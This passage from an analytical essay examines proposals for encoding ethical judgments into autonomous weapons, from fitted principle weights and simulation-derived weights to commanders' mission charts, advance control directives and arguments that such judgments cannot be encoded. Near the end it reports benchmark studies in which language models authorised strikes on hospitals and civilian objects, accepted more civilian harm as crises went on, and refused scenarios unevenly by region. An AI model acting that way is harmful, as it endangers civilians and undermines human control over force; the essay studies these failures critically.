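The assault violates civilian non-maleficence, so its total is 1.00. The air strike violates proportionality, so its total is 0.25. Then ΔV = 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75, and the model chooses the air strike.

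This calculation uses none of the casualty figures. The model's input records only which principle each action violates, so the result depends only on which of the two weights is larger. It would be the same if the assault put seven civilians at risk instead of 700. The formula allows for partial violations, but then the result would depend on the scale someone chose, as it did for the patrol aircraft.

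The result also depends on how people label each action. In the last-ditch scenario, surrender counts as a violation of necessity, although it is hard to see how surrendering can break a rule about when to use force. The model gives prospect of success zero weight, so it recommends a counter-offensive that its designers chose as an example of a lost cause. The model also cannot reject both options. One respondent commented that much better options than the two offered were often available.

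### How well the model matched the experts

Reed and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they disagreed as often as they agreed. This measure is easier to understand as the share of comparisons in which two raters preferred the same action or both answered "neither".

| Rater | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Relative Ethical Violation model, fitted weights | 47% |
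| Refitted Metric of Evil | 38% |
| Other experts | 37% |
| Non-experts | 37% |
| Random answers | 36% |
| Model with weight only on harm to civilians | 31% |
| Model with four equal weights | 18% |

The experts agreed with each other barely more often than they agreed with random answers. The last two rows give more information about their views. With equal weights, the model always answers "neither", so its 18 per cent agreement means that the experts chose "neither" about 18 per cent of the time. If that share was about the same in each scenario, only about 44 per cent of their answers in the three scenarios involving harm to civilians favoured the action that spared the civilians.

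Reed and colleagues report, as their main finding, that the fitted model agrees more closely with the experts than they do with one another. But any rule that gives the most popular answer can do this. Suppose 60 per cent of experts prefer one action and 40 per cent prefer the other. A rule that always chooses the first agrees with 60 per cent of them, while two experts picked at random agree only 52 per cent of the time. The model's higher agreement shows that it captured something of the majority view, not that it judges better than an expert.

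The model's lead was statistically significant in the study's tests, but those tests rest on 1,000 random splits of the same 86 experts in half. Repeating the split adds no new people, so a difference as small as the one between non-experts and random answers could easily disappear with another group of respondents.

Reed and colleagues also measured the model's agreement with the experts on the same six scenarios they had used to fit its weights, which gave the model an advantage. Dividing the experts into halves does not remove this advantage, because both halves answered the same questions. A stronger test would fit the weights to some scenarios and use them to predict the experts' answers to others, but the study does not report one. The Metric of Evil's weights changed from one set of cases to the next, which is a reason to expect lower agreement on new scenarios.

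### The order of the weights and their size

A more basic problem is that the survey could not measure the size of the weights. Each scenario pits one principle against another, so if violations are all or nothing, the model's answer depends only on which of the two has the larger weight. The 625 combinations of weights that Reed and colleagues tried can produce only 75 different sets of answers, one for each way of ranking four principles with ties allowed. Any weights in the same order as the fitted ones would agree with the experts equally well.

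The sizes of the weights do matter when a plan violates more than one principle. Suppose plan P harms civilians, and plan Q violates both necessity and proportionality. The second set of weights below is invented, but it produces the same results as the first in all six scenarios.

| Weights for civilians, necessity, proportionality and success | Total for P | Total for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
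| 1.00, 0.65, 0.25, 0.00 (fitted) | 1.00 | 0.90 | Q |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 (invented) | 1.00 | 1.70 | P |

The survey gives no reason to prefer either set, but a planning weapon would spare the civilians with the first and harm them with the second.

The fitted weights also behave like a lexical ordering, even though the weighted sum was supposed to be an alternative to one. The weight for civilians (1.00) is greater than the other three combined (0.90), and the weight for necessity is greater than the two below it. When violations are all-or-nothing, a plan that harms civilians therefore always ranks below one that does not, and the other principles only break ties.

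Reed and colleagues also conclude that no principle, not even avoiding harm to civilians, completely overshadowed the others. A version of their model that counted only harm to civilians did much worse than the fitted model, but it had to answer "neither" in the three scenarios where no action harms civilians. A strict order that put civilians first and used the other principles to break ties would have scored exactly as well as the fitted model.

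Scenarios in which one action breaks a serious principle and the other breaks two lesser ones would help measure the sizes of the weights. Reed and colleagues suggest adding more principles and options, and perhaps using different weights in different situations. They also warn that somebody could adjust the weights to justify a questionable action. This would be easy if the evidence supports many sets of weights equally well.

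### Weights taken from simulations

A more recent proposal would calculate the weights instead of asking people for them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) want to test military AI in more simulated situations than a person could judge one by one. People would design the ethical measures before the simulation and choose a course of action afterwards. During the simulation, software would set the weights based on how each measure varies.

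They reason that a measure is useful only if it distinguishes one case from another. If casualties are high in every scenario, they say, casualties contribute less to the decision and should get less weight.

If every plan would kill seven people, the number of deaths cannot help anyone choose between them. A weighted sum already accounts for this, because equal deaths add the same amount to every score at any weight. Reducing the weight on civilian protection only matters when the death tolls differ, and then it can do harm. Suppose seven casualties has come up so often that the software gives civilian protection a weight of 0.1 and the mission a weight of 0.9. It could then rank a plan that would kill nobody below a deadlier one that does slightly better on the mission.

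| Plan | Mission value | Protection (worst case 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, seven casualties | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| New plan, no casualties | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The software chooses the usual attack, which gains another tenth of the mission's value but kills seven more people. With equal weights, the new plan would score higher, 0.95 to 0.65.

Akay and colleagues offer three formulas based on the *variance* of each measure, which is how widely its values spread across the simulated situations. None of the formulas measures importance. For each measure, the software calculates each option's share of the total variance. In their example, the options are two scenarios in which armed forces might use an autonomous weapon, and the measures are force protection and proportionality.

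The first formula calculates the *entropy* of these shares, which is highest when the shares are equal, and gives more weight to measures with higher entropy. This is the reverse of Akay and colleagues' stated aim, which is to avoid giving a measure a high weight if its variance is similar for every option. The formula also ignores the size of the variance, so a measure that hardly changes can get as much weight as one that changes enormously if their shares are the same.

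The second formula uses an expert's forecast of the shares and gives more weight to measures on which the forecast and the simulation differ. In the example, the forecast was nearly right for force protection but less accurate for proportionality, so proportionality gets 93 per cent of the weight. If the forecast for proportionality had been exactly right, its weight would have been zero.

The third formula compares each measure's entropy with that of the others. With only two measures, it always gives both the same value, so each gets a weight of 50 regardless of the simulation results.

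The choice of formula changes the ranking. Scenario 1 has average values of 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and scenario 2 has 8 and 10.

| Formula | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Difference from the expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Comparison with other measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

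Akay and colleagues accept that their weights differ from a person's view of what is important. They reply that the decision-maker has already approved each measure and its range, and that the range should reflect the measure's importance. But if the ranges already express the right priorities, multiplying the measures by unequal weights will distort those priorities. If an official had approved ranges that made the two measures equally important, the second formula would make one of them 13 times as important as the other.

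In testing, such a distortion might only mean that the simulation covers the wrong cases, and a commander would still make the final choice. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could itself simulate many situations, derive the weights, and then decide whether to fire at a target. Nobody would then have chosen how much civilian harm should count in that attack, and the weight could change whenever the software ran different simulations.

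## The view that commanders should set the values for each mission

An armed force could have a commander decide before each mission how much civilian harm should count, instead of using a survey or a simulation to set that value. Nobody would then need to program general ethics into the weapon. The commander, knowing the place, time and purpose of the mission, would state what the weapon should do, what it must never do and which task comes first, and the software would follow those orders.

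One practical argument for this view is that ranking plans for one road on one afternoon is a much smaller problem than ranking them for every war. If the road has no museum or hotel, for example, nobody has to decide which matters more.

The other argument is about responsibility. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues hold that only human beings can take on moral responsibility, so investigators must be able to trace a robot's failure to a particular person. A commander who signed the mission's limits that morning is easier to identify than an engineer who chose a default scale years earlier.

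### Mission orders that software can check

Brutzman and colleagues, from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, model their software on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out simple commands such as turning the rudder. The middle level performs largely scripted tasks, such as searching an area. The top level does the work of the ship's commander, and most of the ethical limits apply there.

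At the top level, a mission is a chart of goals. Staff write it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which software can display as a diagram for people or translate into a program. Three routes lead out of each goal:

- The vehicle takes the *success* route when it has achieved the goal.
- It takes the *failure* route only when it can no longer achieve the goal. An engine that does not start at the first attempt does not count.
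- It takes the *constraint* route when it recognises that continuing would break an ethical limit.

Brutzman and colleagues separate the last two because they often require different next steps. For example, a system may have reason to go home if its camera breaks, but to wait if there is a crowd near the target.

The patrol aircraft's mission could look like this:

| Goal | Success | Failure | Constraint |
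|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey the road | Go to 2 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 2. Find the truck and follow it until it nears the road | Go to 3 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 3. Attack the truck | Go to 5 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Keep watch and ask for orders | Go to 3 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Return to base | End | Land at the reserve airfield | Land at the reserve airfield |

Suppose the aircraft finishes the survey, finds the truck and follows it towards the road. It then moves to goal 3, to which the commander has attached the constraint "no civilians nearby". The truck has stopped beside a busy market, so the aircraft moves to goal 4. If the commander approves an attack after the crowd has left, the aircraft returns to goal 3. If the commander refuses, or nobody answers within 15 minutes, goal 4 fails and the aircraft flies home.

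Goals 3 and 4 form a loop. Loops made proofs difficult, so Brutzman and colleagues used to restrict them. They now permit loops with a time limit that guarantees the mission will end.

When a condition is broken, an agent following the default belief-desire-intention procedure might look for another way to attack the same truck. The chart prevents this because the commander has already decided what the aircraft does next.

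Before the mission, a second program checks the chart against a record of which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise in time. The program can then prove that the vehicles are capable of their goals, that no route through the chart breaks a constraint, and that at least one route might achieve the mission. If the record did not list "civilians nearby" among the constraints the aircraft can recognise, the mission would fail the check. The staff could then add a rule that the aircraft must consult a person before any attack.

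These proofs are about the chart and the record, which may not match the world. The record holds only a yes or a no, so if a sensor detects a crowd nine times out of ten, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a yes. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can tell when it is about to break a constraint, and they leave the exact meaning of each constraint to documents outside the model. The chart would pass even if the programmer took "nearby" to mean 50 metres and the commander took it to mean 500.

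The checking language can also cause errors, because it treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If a rule required every attack to have a supervising commander and the order named none, the program might infer that an unnamed commander exists instead of reporting the omission. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring a replacement that avoids this problem. Their group has run sea trials with two underwater vehicles, but the 2022 paper gives no results from a mission in which an ethical constraint changed what a vehicle did.

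With a mission written this way, a planning weapon may work out how to search for the truck, but it has little else to plan because a person has already chosen its goals and their order. Brutzman and colleagues accept this limit because a system that pursues numerical rewards might put a mission reward ahead of ethical behaviour. They also assume that any conflict between ethical priorities has already been resolved in the mission plan, so the commander has to do that work, which is the hardest part, before take-off.

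### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests how a commander might set the values for each mission. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with systems that no person can usefully supervise. Some act too fast for people to follow, others, such as undersea patrols, are so slow that people stop paying attention, and a swarm may contain too many machines to watch at once.

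She bases the idea on the *advance care directive*, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In an *advance control directive*, a commander would decide how a weapon should behave when nobody can intervene.

The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would run the system through many simulated scenarios at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence and speeding up an undersea patrol. The directive would then record, among other things:

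- the missions, terrain and weather it covers
- the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks
- the legal rules that apply
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- what the system must record for a later review

For the patrol aircraft, the commander would have to decide how long the authorisation to attack the truck lasts, how many bystanders would rule out an attack, and whether the aircraft could leave its survey to follow a suspicious van. Devitt stresses that a directive must also cover failures to act. She asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded ship, a case commanders could easily overlook.

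Signing a directive would not by itself make the commander responsible. In medicine, a directive carries less weight if the patient was poorly informed or discussed it only once. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, so a commander who saw only the facts that suited someone else's agenda could not bear full moral responsibility for the result.

Devitt herself points out that directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations cannot cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to functions for which planning works, and that the machine will not revise the agreement later. The first point is good, but the second helps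 less because much of the trouble in medicine comes from changing circumstances, and circumstances in war also change quickly.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. A doctor or relative interprets a care directive when the time comes, but a weapon out of contact has only its software. And patients accept risks to their own lives, while a commander largely accepts risks to other people's lives. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal liability and *moral injury*, the psychological harm of having taken part in something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to take care, but the people in the market still haven't agreed to anything. An advance control directive can establish who is responsible for an attack, but it lacks the authority that a care directive gets from the patient's consent.

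Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification. She does not argue that armed forces should use such weapons.

### Ethical boundaries in the commander's intent

Armies already use a short statement called the *commander's intent*, which gives the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. In *Enhancing Ethical Decision-Making*, Blanding (2025) proposes that this statement should also define ethical boundaries, including which actions are permissible. Blanding, a retired US Army colonel, draws mainly on his long service and does not test the idea.

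He recommends flexible rules and some deliberate vagueness so that human subordinates can adapt. A soldier told to protect the convoy and respect the local population would probably hold fire at the market without a rule about markets. For software, somebody would have to turn that instruction into conditions, and the result would again be a chart of goals and constraints. A language model might interpret the instruction directly, but its interpretation would then supply the values that the commander was supposed to set.

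The proposal is more useful to the people who write the chart, because they can check their constraints against the ethical boundaries a commander has stated.

### Whether control at the planning stage is enough

The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise enough human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject this as a general rule. They think control at the planning stage may work for targets that planners know about and can locate with reasonable certainty. But it helps little with targets that appear during the mission, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch.

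*Meaningful human control* is the idea, common in the Geneva talks, that people must have real influence over the use of force. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, this means that people must catch the weapon's mistakes before it harms civilians, be in a position where a court could hold them responsible for a crime, and make the decisions about people's lives themselves rather than leave those decisions to a machine.

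How much control this takes depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels.

| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | By international agreement, for example against planned targets or where no civilians are present |
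| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | By international agreement, for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not allowed, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is really a person's |

The default matters because any use that states have not discussed would stay at level 1 or 2. Weapons that learn, act in swarms or wait over an area for targets would also need more control, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

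The philosopher Susanne Burri defends commanders' ability to decide in advance. She argues that a conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders would need to be confident that the battlefield will resemble what they expect, and that they cannot have this confidence in a crowded, changing place. After a disaster, a commander could plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

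The disagreement is partly about where the weapon will be used. A commander's knowledge of the situation may stay accurate for hours on the open sea, but it may be wrong within minutes beside a market. Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile favours caution. An early version could only search for targets itself, within an area that a person had designated. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target.

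### Which tasks would need fresh authorisation

The patrol aircraft's survey is a task to perform and could continue under the original order. If the task were an attack, Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want an operator to confirm that nothing had changed that might make it unlawful.

When the system resumes a task, as with the truck, a directive could permit tracking but require new approval for an attack. When it exploits an opportunity, as with the van, the directive could permit watching and reporting. If the directive also permitted attacks on vehicles nobody had mentioned, the commander would be approving targets without knowing what they were.

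The proposals differ on what a weapon should do when its radio link fails. An aircraft following the chart above would wait for 15 minutes and return home. An advance control directive could in principle let it attack within limits the commander had approved. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out nearly every such attack, because a weapon that nobody can contact is operating at level 5.

Their position seems better wherever civilians may be present, but if losing contact always ends an attack, an enemy can stop one by jamming the radio. Armed forces will therefore be tempted to write broader directives, and the broader a directive is, the less the commander has generally decided.

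### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to setting values in advance is that orders cannot provide for every conflict between those values. A directive that depended on just ten yes-or-no facts would have to cover 1,024 situations. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

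Defenders can reply that the orders do not have to anticipate everything if they include a default, which is to withdraw or request new orders in any case they do not cover. The commander then has to describe only the situations in which the weapon may act, which is a far shorter list.

The reply works well when the software can detect that it is outside its orders, but it may not be able to. Under Devitt's directives, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios that the commander approved. But she also describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs. The software would treat that as a foreseen case and would not request orders.

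Withdrawal can also do harm, for example if it leaves the convoy to drive over a mine. The chart helps a little, because a commander can choose a different default for each goal. It may be best to stay and watch during the survey but to break off during an attack. But this again requires the commander to anticipate the danger.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy leaves much of this to commanders. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons must pass reviews on this point, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of Bloomberg's June report. The directive sets no fixed level of control, and senior officials can authorise exceptions to its restrictions, as Amoroso and Tamburrini observed of the 2012 version.

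The White House's 90-day deadline for the Pentagon to update the directive passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists. Other decisions point towards more autonomy. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine approved in April warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

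AI developers can set their own limits through contracts and terms of use. These limits would matter most for a planning weapon built on a commercial language model. They would not bind an armed force that wrote its own software or changed supplier, and a developer could usually revise its standard terms without any government's consent.

The Geneva talks reached a decision in November 2026, at a review conference held every five years. A group of government experts had already drafted "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to spend one year turning them into a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

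Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to give the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

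The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. Under a treaty with these rules, a weapon that follows a commander's chart of goals would be easier to defend than one that forms its own goals. But a weapon that targets people directly would still be banned, however carefully the commander had written the chart.

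## The view that these judgments cannot be encoded

All the proposals so far require someone to put a moral judgment into a form that software can use, whether as a rule, a weight or a commander's directive. Many critics of autonomous weapons think this is impossible, or would not help even if it were possible. In *Banning killer robots*, Symons quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who objects that algorithms would "translate human lives into numerical values", and that killing people on this basis would reduce them to objects and undermine their dignity.

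Docherty objects both that the numbers are wrong and that a calculation should never decide who dies. Better numbers might answer the first objection, but not the second. Critics also argue that the relevant facts depend too heavily on context for any list of features to capture them, and that there are mathematical limits on what a computer can decide. Any of these four arguments could be wrong without the others being wrong.

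### No common unit for lives and military advantage

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012) distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is to limit the harm from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already has software for this. In Sharkey's example, 200 children are at a school near the target, and the software finds a bomb that would kill only 50 of them.

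The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Someone has to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage and consider whether the attack might turn the local population against the attacker. Sharkey, a computer scientist, calls this "a human qualitative and subjective decision". Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, likewise says nobody has a metric for disproportionate harm.

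In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) adds that the values of lives and military objectives are not fixed beforehand, because people partly set them when they judge a particular attack. If he is right, a designer who enters these values in advance is making that judgment without the facts of the case.

The Red Cross has been more guarded. Jakob Kellenberger, then its president, said in a 2011 speech quoted by Asaro that programming a weapon to apply the law of war "may well prove impossible", but also that a robot could be programmed to behave more cautiously than a human being. He doubted whether engineers could make such a weapon reliable, and did not question whether lives and military advantage can be measured in the same unit.

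Philosophers describe the problem more exactly as a choice between *incommensurable* options, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal either (Wang, 2025, *AI Agents and Hard Choices*). A classic example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If the two options were equal, a slight improvement in one would settle the matter. But the student might be just as torn after learning that he could contribute a little more to the war effort.

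At a mission weight of 0.6, the patrol aircraft's software scored tracking the truck at 0.74 and striking it at 0.72. Suppose a commander considers both plans and cannot say that either is better. She then learns that the strike would probably kill six civilians instead of seven. She may still be unable to choose, but the strike's score rises to 0.76, so the software switches from tracking the truck to attacking it.

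Wang argues that a weighted sum cannot represent incommensurability, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Another common method, *Pareto optimisation*, does not add the criteria together. It discards a plan only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. But this method does not identify hard choices either. In Wang's example, it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake as options, though nobody would find it difficult to choose between them.

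One objection is that human commanders have no common unit either, yet they approve and reject attacks all the time. The law forbids *excessive* harm without giving them a formula, and lawyers commonly ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have ordered the attack. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) discusses the view that this gives armed forces wide latitude to harm civilians.

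This reply refutes the claim that nobody can decide without a common unit. It also simplifies the programmer's task. Software would not need an exact exchange rate between lives and military advantage if it could recognise harm that every reasonable commander would call excessive, such as destroying a crowded market to stop one truck.

The reply does not deal with the close cases. People can notice that a choice is hard and then think longer or ask for advice, while software that maximises a score acts on the higher number. Designers could partly correct this by using a range of weights. For example, the software might rank one plan above another only if it scores higher at every mission weight from 0.4 to 0.7. Tracking scores higher than the strike at 0.4 but lower at 0.7, so the software would report that it cannot rank them. It would report the same if the strike's expected deaths fell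 from seven to six.

Wang agrees that engineers might find a way for a system to identify hard choices, and explores one possible design. Resolving those choices is harder. A person can deliberate until a preference forms, but in Wang's view software could only pick arbitrarily unless it were free to modify its own objectives. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, gives a reason not to allow a weapon that freedom. An AI that could reflect on its instructions might reject them, which would make it too unpredictable for military use.

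The weapon would therefore need a default for hard choices, such as holding fire or asking a person. Somebody would also have to choose the range of weights. If the range were very narrow, the software would again settle nearly every close case by itself, and if it were very wide, the software could rank hardly any courses of action. This choice would matter more than a single commander's judgment because the software would apply the same range in every attack.

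### Facts that depend on context

Even who counts as a lawful target can depend on facts that a camera cannot record. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Asaro describes the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, which sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side in the conflict against the other.

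Suppose the driver of the van is burying explosives beside the road. If he means to destroy the convoy, he probably meets all three conditions. If he means to kill a neighbour in a family feud, he does not meet the third, because violence between civilians does not count as taking part in the war. The aircraft's pictures could look the same in both cases. Asaro points out that the Red Cross calls these conditions guidelines rather than rules, because a person has to interpret them.

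Sharkey finds the same difficulty in the definition of a civilian. A programmer has to specify every element of a procedure, but the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

Schieman, writing from the US military academy at West Point, adds in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) that the meaning of a legal rule can depend on a single word. The 1977 protocol requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How strict this rule is depends on what "reasonable" means, which varies with a community's norms.

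Rules also have to be read together. A 1907 treaty forbids killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which the sentence does not mention. Rules can also conflict. The law protects vehicles marked with a red cross so that the wounded can get care. But in campaigns against insurgents, commanders have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Schieman argues that the treaty text alone cannot show whether those orders struck the right balance.

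Critics disagree about whether this difficulty is permanent. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) concluded that fully autonomous robots would be unable to meet the legal standards. Sharkey suspected the problem might be computationally intractable, but as a scientist he would not rule out a breakthrough. Taddeo and Blanchard think more refined weapons might, in theory, satisfy the legal principles.

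The best reply to this view is that a weapon must comply with the law but does not have to understand it. A soldier can treat civilians properly without being able to define "civilian". Schieman has some sympathy for this reply, because machines that acted lawfully might protect people better than soldiers do, even if no one had programmed the rules into them. Modern AI also learns from examples, so it does not need a list of defining features.

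Another reply is that the commander can consider the context before launching the weapon. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the law requires only that the use be lawful given what is known at deployment. Like other control at the planning stage, this helps little when circumstances change during the mission.

Schieman doubts that learning from examples is enough. A network trained on lawful attacks might learn a rule that only resembles the ban on attacking civilians, perhaps with exceptions nobody intended, and its designers could not read that rule. Such networks also do best on cases similar to their training examples, and wars often produce cases unlike them.

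*WARBENCH* (2026) tested large language models on military scenarios. The more advanced models avoided the most flagrant violations but occasionally misjudged proportionality when several objectives competed. Small models frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, and their answers showed no sign that they had recognised these places as protected. A weapon out of radio contact might have to rely on a small model, because it could carry only limited computing power.

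The models in *WARBENCH* also seemed to be influenced by the region where a scenario was set, which should make no difference to whether an attack is lawful. They refused some scenarios set in other regions but none set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although these were just as violent and involved equally difficult humanitarian problems.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose to attack civilian objects in some simulations. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 of these attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

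Drinkall used models as sold to the public and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Newer AI weakens the argument from context. In 2012 a critic could reasonably say that no program could take in a whole situation. Advanced language models can now read a description of a situation and often avoid the worst choices. It is harder to show that a model responds to the facts that matter and ignores the rest, including in situations unlike any its developers tested.

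These tests also largely avoid the problem with the van, because a tester who describes the scenario in words has already decided what is going on, whereas a weapon would have to work that out from its sensors. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says that weighing a detected threat against the risks of a response will usually require some human control.

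### A choice that no algorithm can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) try to prove that a machine cannot always act morally. They start with the trolley problem and change it step by step, each time removing one excuse for a wrong choice.

Their first version resembles the tram dilemma that Lindner and colleagues used, with children on one track, workers on the other, and no clearly right choice. In the second, the trolley is heading safely towards an empty track, but a villain stands at the switch, ready to send it at the workers, and the only way to stop her is to shoot. She is about to change her mind, so the shot would injure her for nothing, but nobody can know that yet. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted in place. Here the right choice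 depends on a fact that the person with the gun does not have.

A human would do no better than a robot in any of these cases. The fourth version removes uncertainty about both the future and the facts. The villain, who now claims to have reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch, and she delivers it in person with all the code. A robot must detain her while it checks whether any input would make the software send a trolley at the workers. It must keep her in custody if such an input exists and eventually release her if none does. The code contains all the information the robot needs, but no algorithm can always reach the right answer.

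The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always solve it. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no.

If D stops when given its own code, H should have returned yes, but then D would run forever. If D runs forever, H should have returned no, but then D would stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

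Englert and colleagues connect this to the switch as follows. For any program P, the villain could write software that, given an input of n bits, runs the first n steps of P. If P has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley at the workers. Otherwise, it sends the trolley to safety. This software always finishes quickly, but some input makes it endanger the workers exactly when P eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether the villain's software was safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

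The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The robot's computer can do no more than a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This is true of every known digital computer.
- The robot may have to check any program whatsoever, with inputs of any length.
- It must get every case right. One wrong answer, or one case in which it never answers, counts as failure.
- The morally right action depends entirely on whether the software contains a dangerous input.

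The proof would hold even if the robot had unlimited time. It does not address whether a human could do better. Englert and colleagues admit that the cases a robot cannot resolve may be rare and artificial.

Changing the second assumption removes the impossibility. If every input were exactly 100 bits long, the robot could in principle test all of the more than a million trillion trillion possible inputs. Engineers can also restrict the software to a form they can check, as Dennis and colleagues did with their aircraft. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a proof that their software meets its specification, which a computer could check. A robot that required such a proof might detain some honest engineers, but it would not approve software that violated the specification.

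A safe default also helps in the military example, where drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and must destroy a convoy only if somebody has tampered with its software to cause crashes. A drone could hold fire while it tested the software on one input after another. It would never attack a harmless convoy and would eventually find the fault in every dangerous one, but it might do so long after the convoy had crashed.

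A broader reply is that a limit on every decision procedure gives no reason to prefer people to machines. A person who checked the code by following a fixed method would face the same limit. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes another set of results, which apply to metrics for comparing outcomes that affect who lives. These results would apply to an official who used such a metric as much as to an AI system.

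The proof is also not about encoding ethics. The moral rule in the fourth version is simple enough for any programmer to write: keep the engineer in custody if her software is dangerous, and release her otherwise. But the robot cannot always work out whether the software is dangerous.

The result does refute any promise that a weapon will make the right choice in every possible case. It is also a useful warning about buying software from an untrusted supplier. Englert and colleagues worry that a government might misuse their theorem by describing a war crime as a provably unavoidable error. That excuse would fail, because the theorem does not show that any particular mistake was unavoidable.

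### Killing on a machine's judgment

Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should. His answer to the moral question would be the same even if the machine ranked courses of action perfectly. He would require a person to review any automated decision to use lethal force, "however good it might be". Kahn (2022) calls this view prohibitionism.

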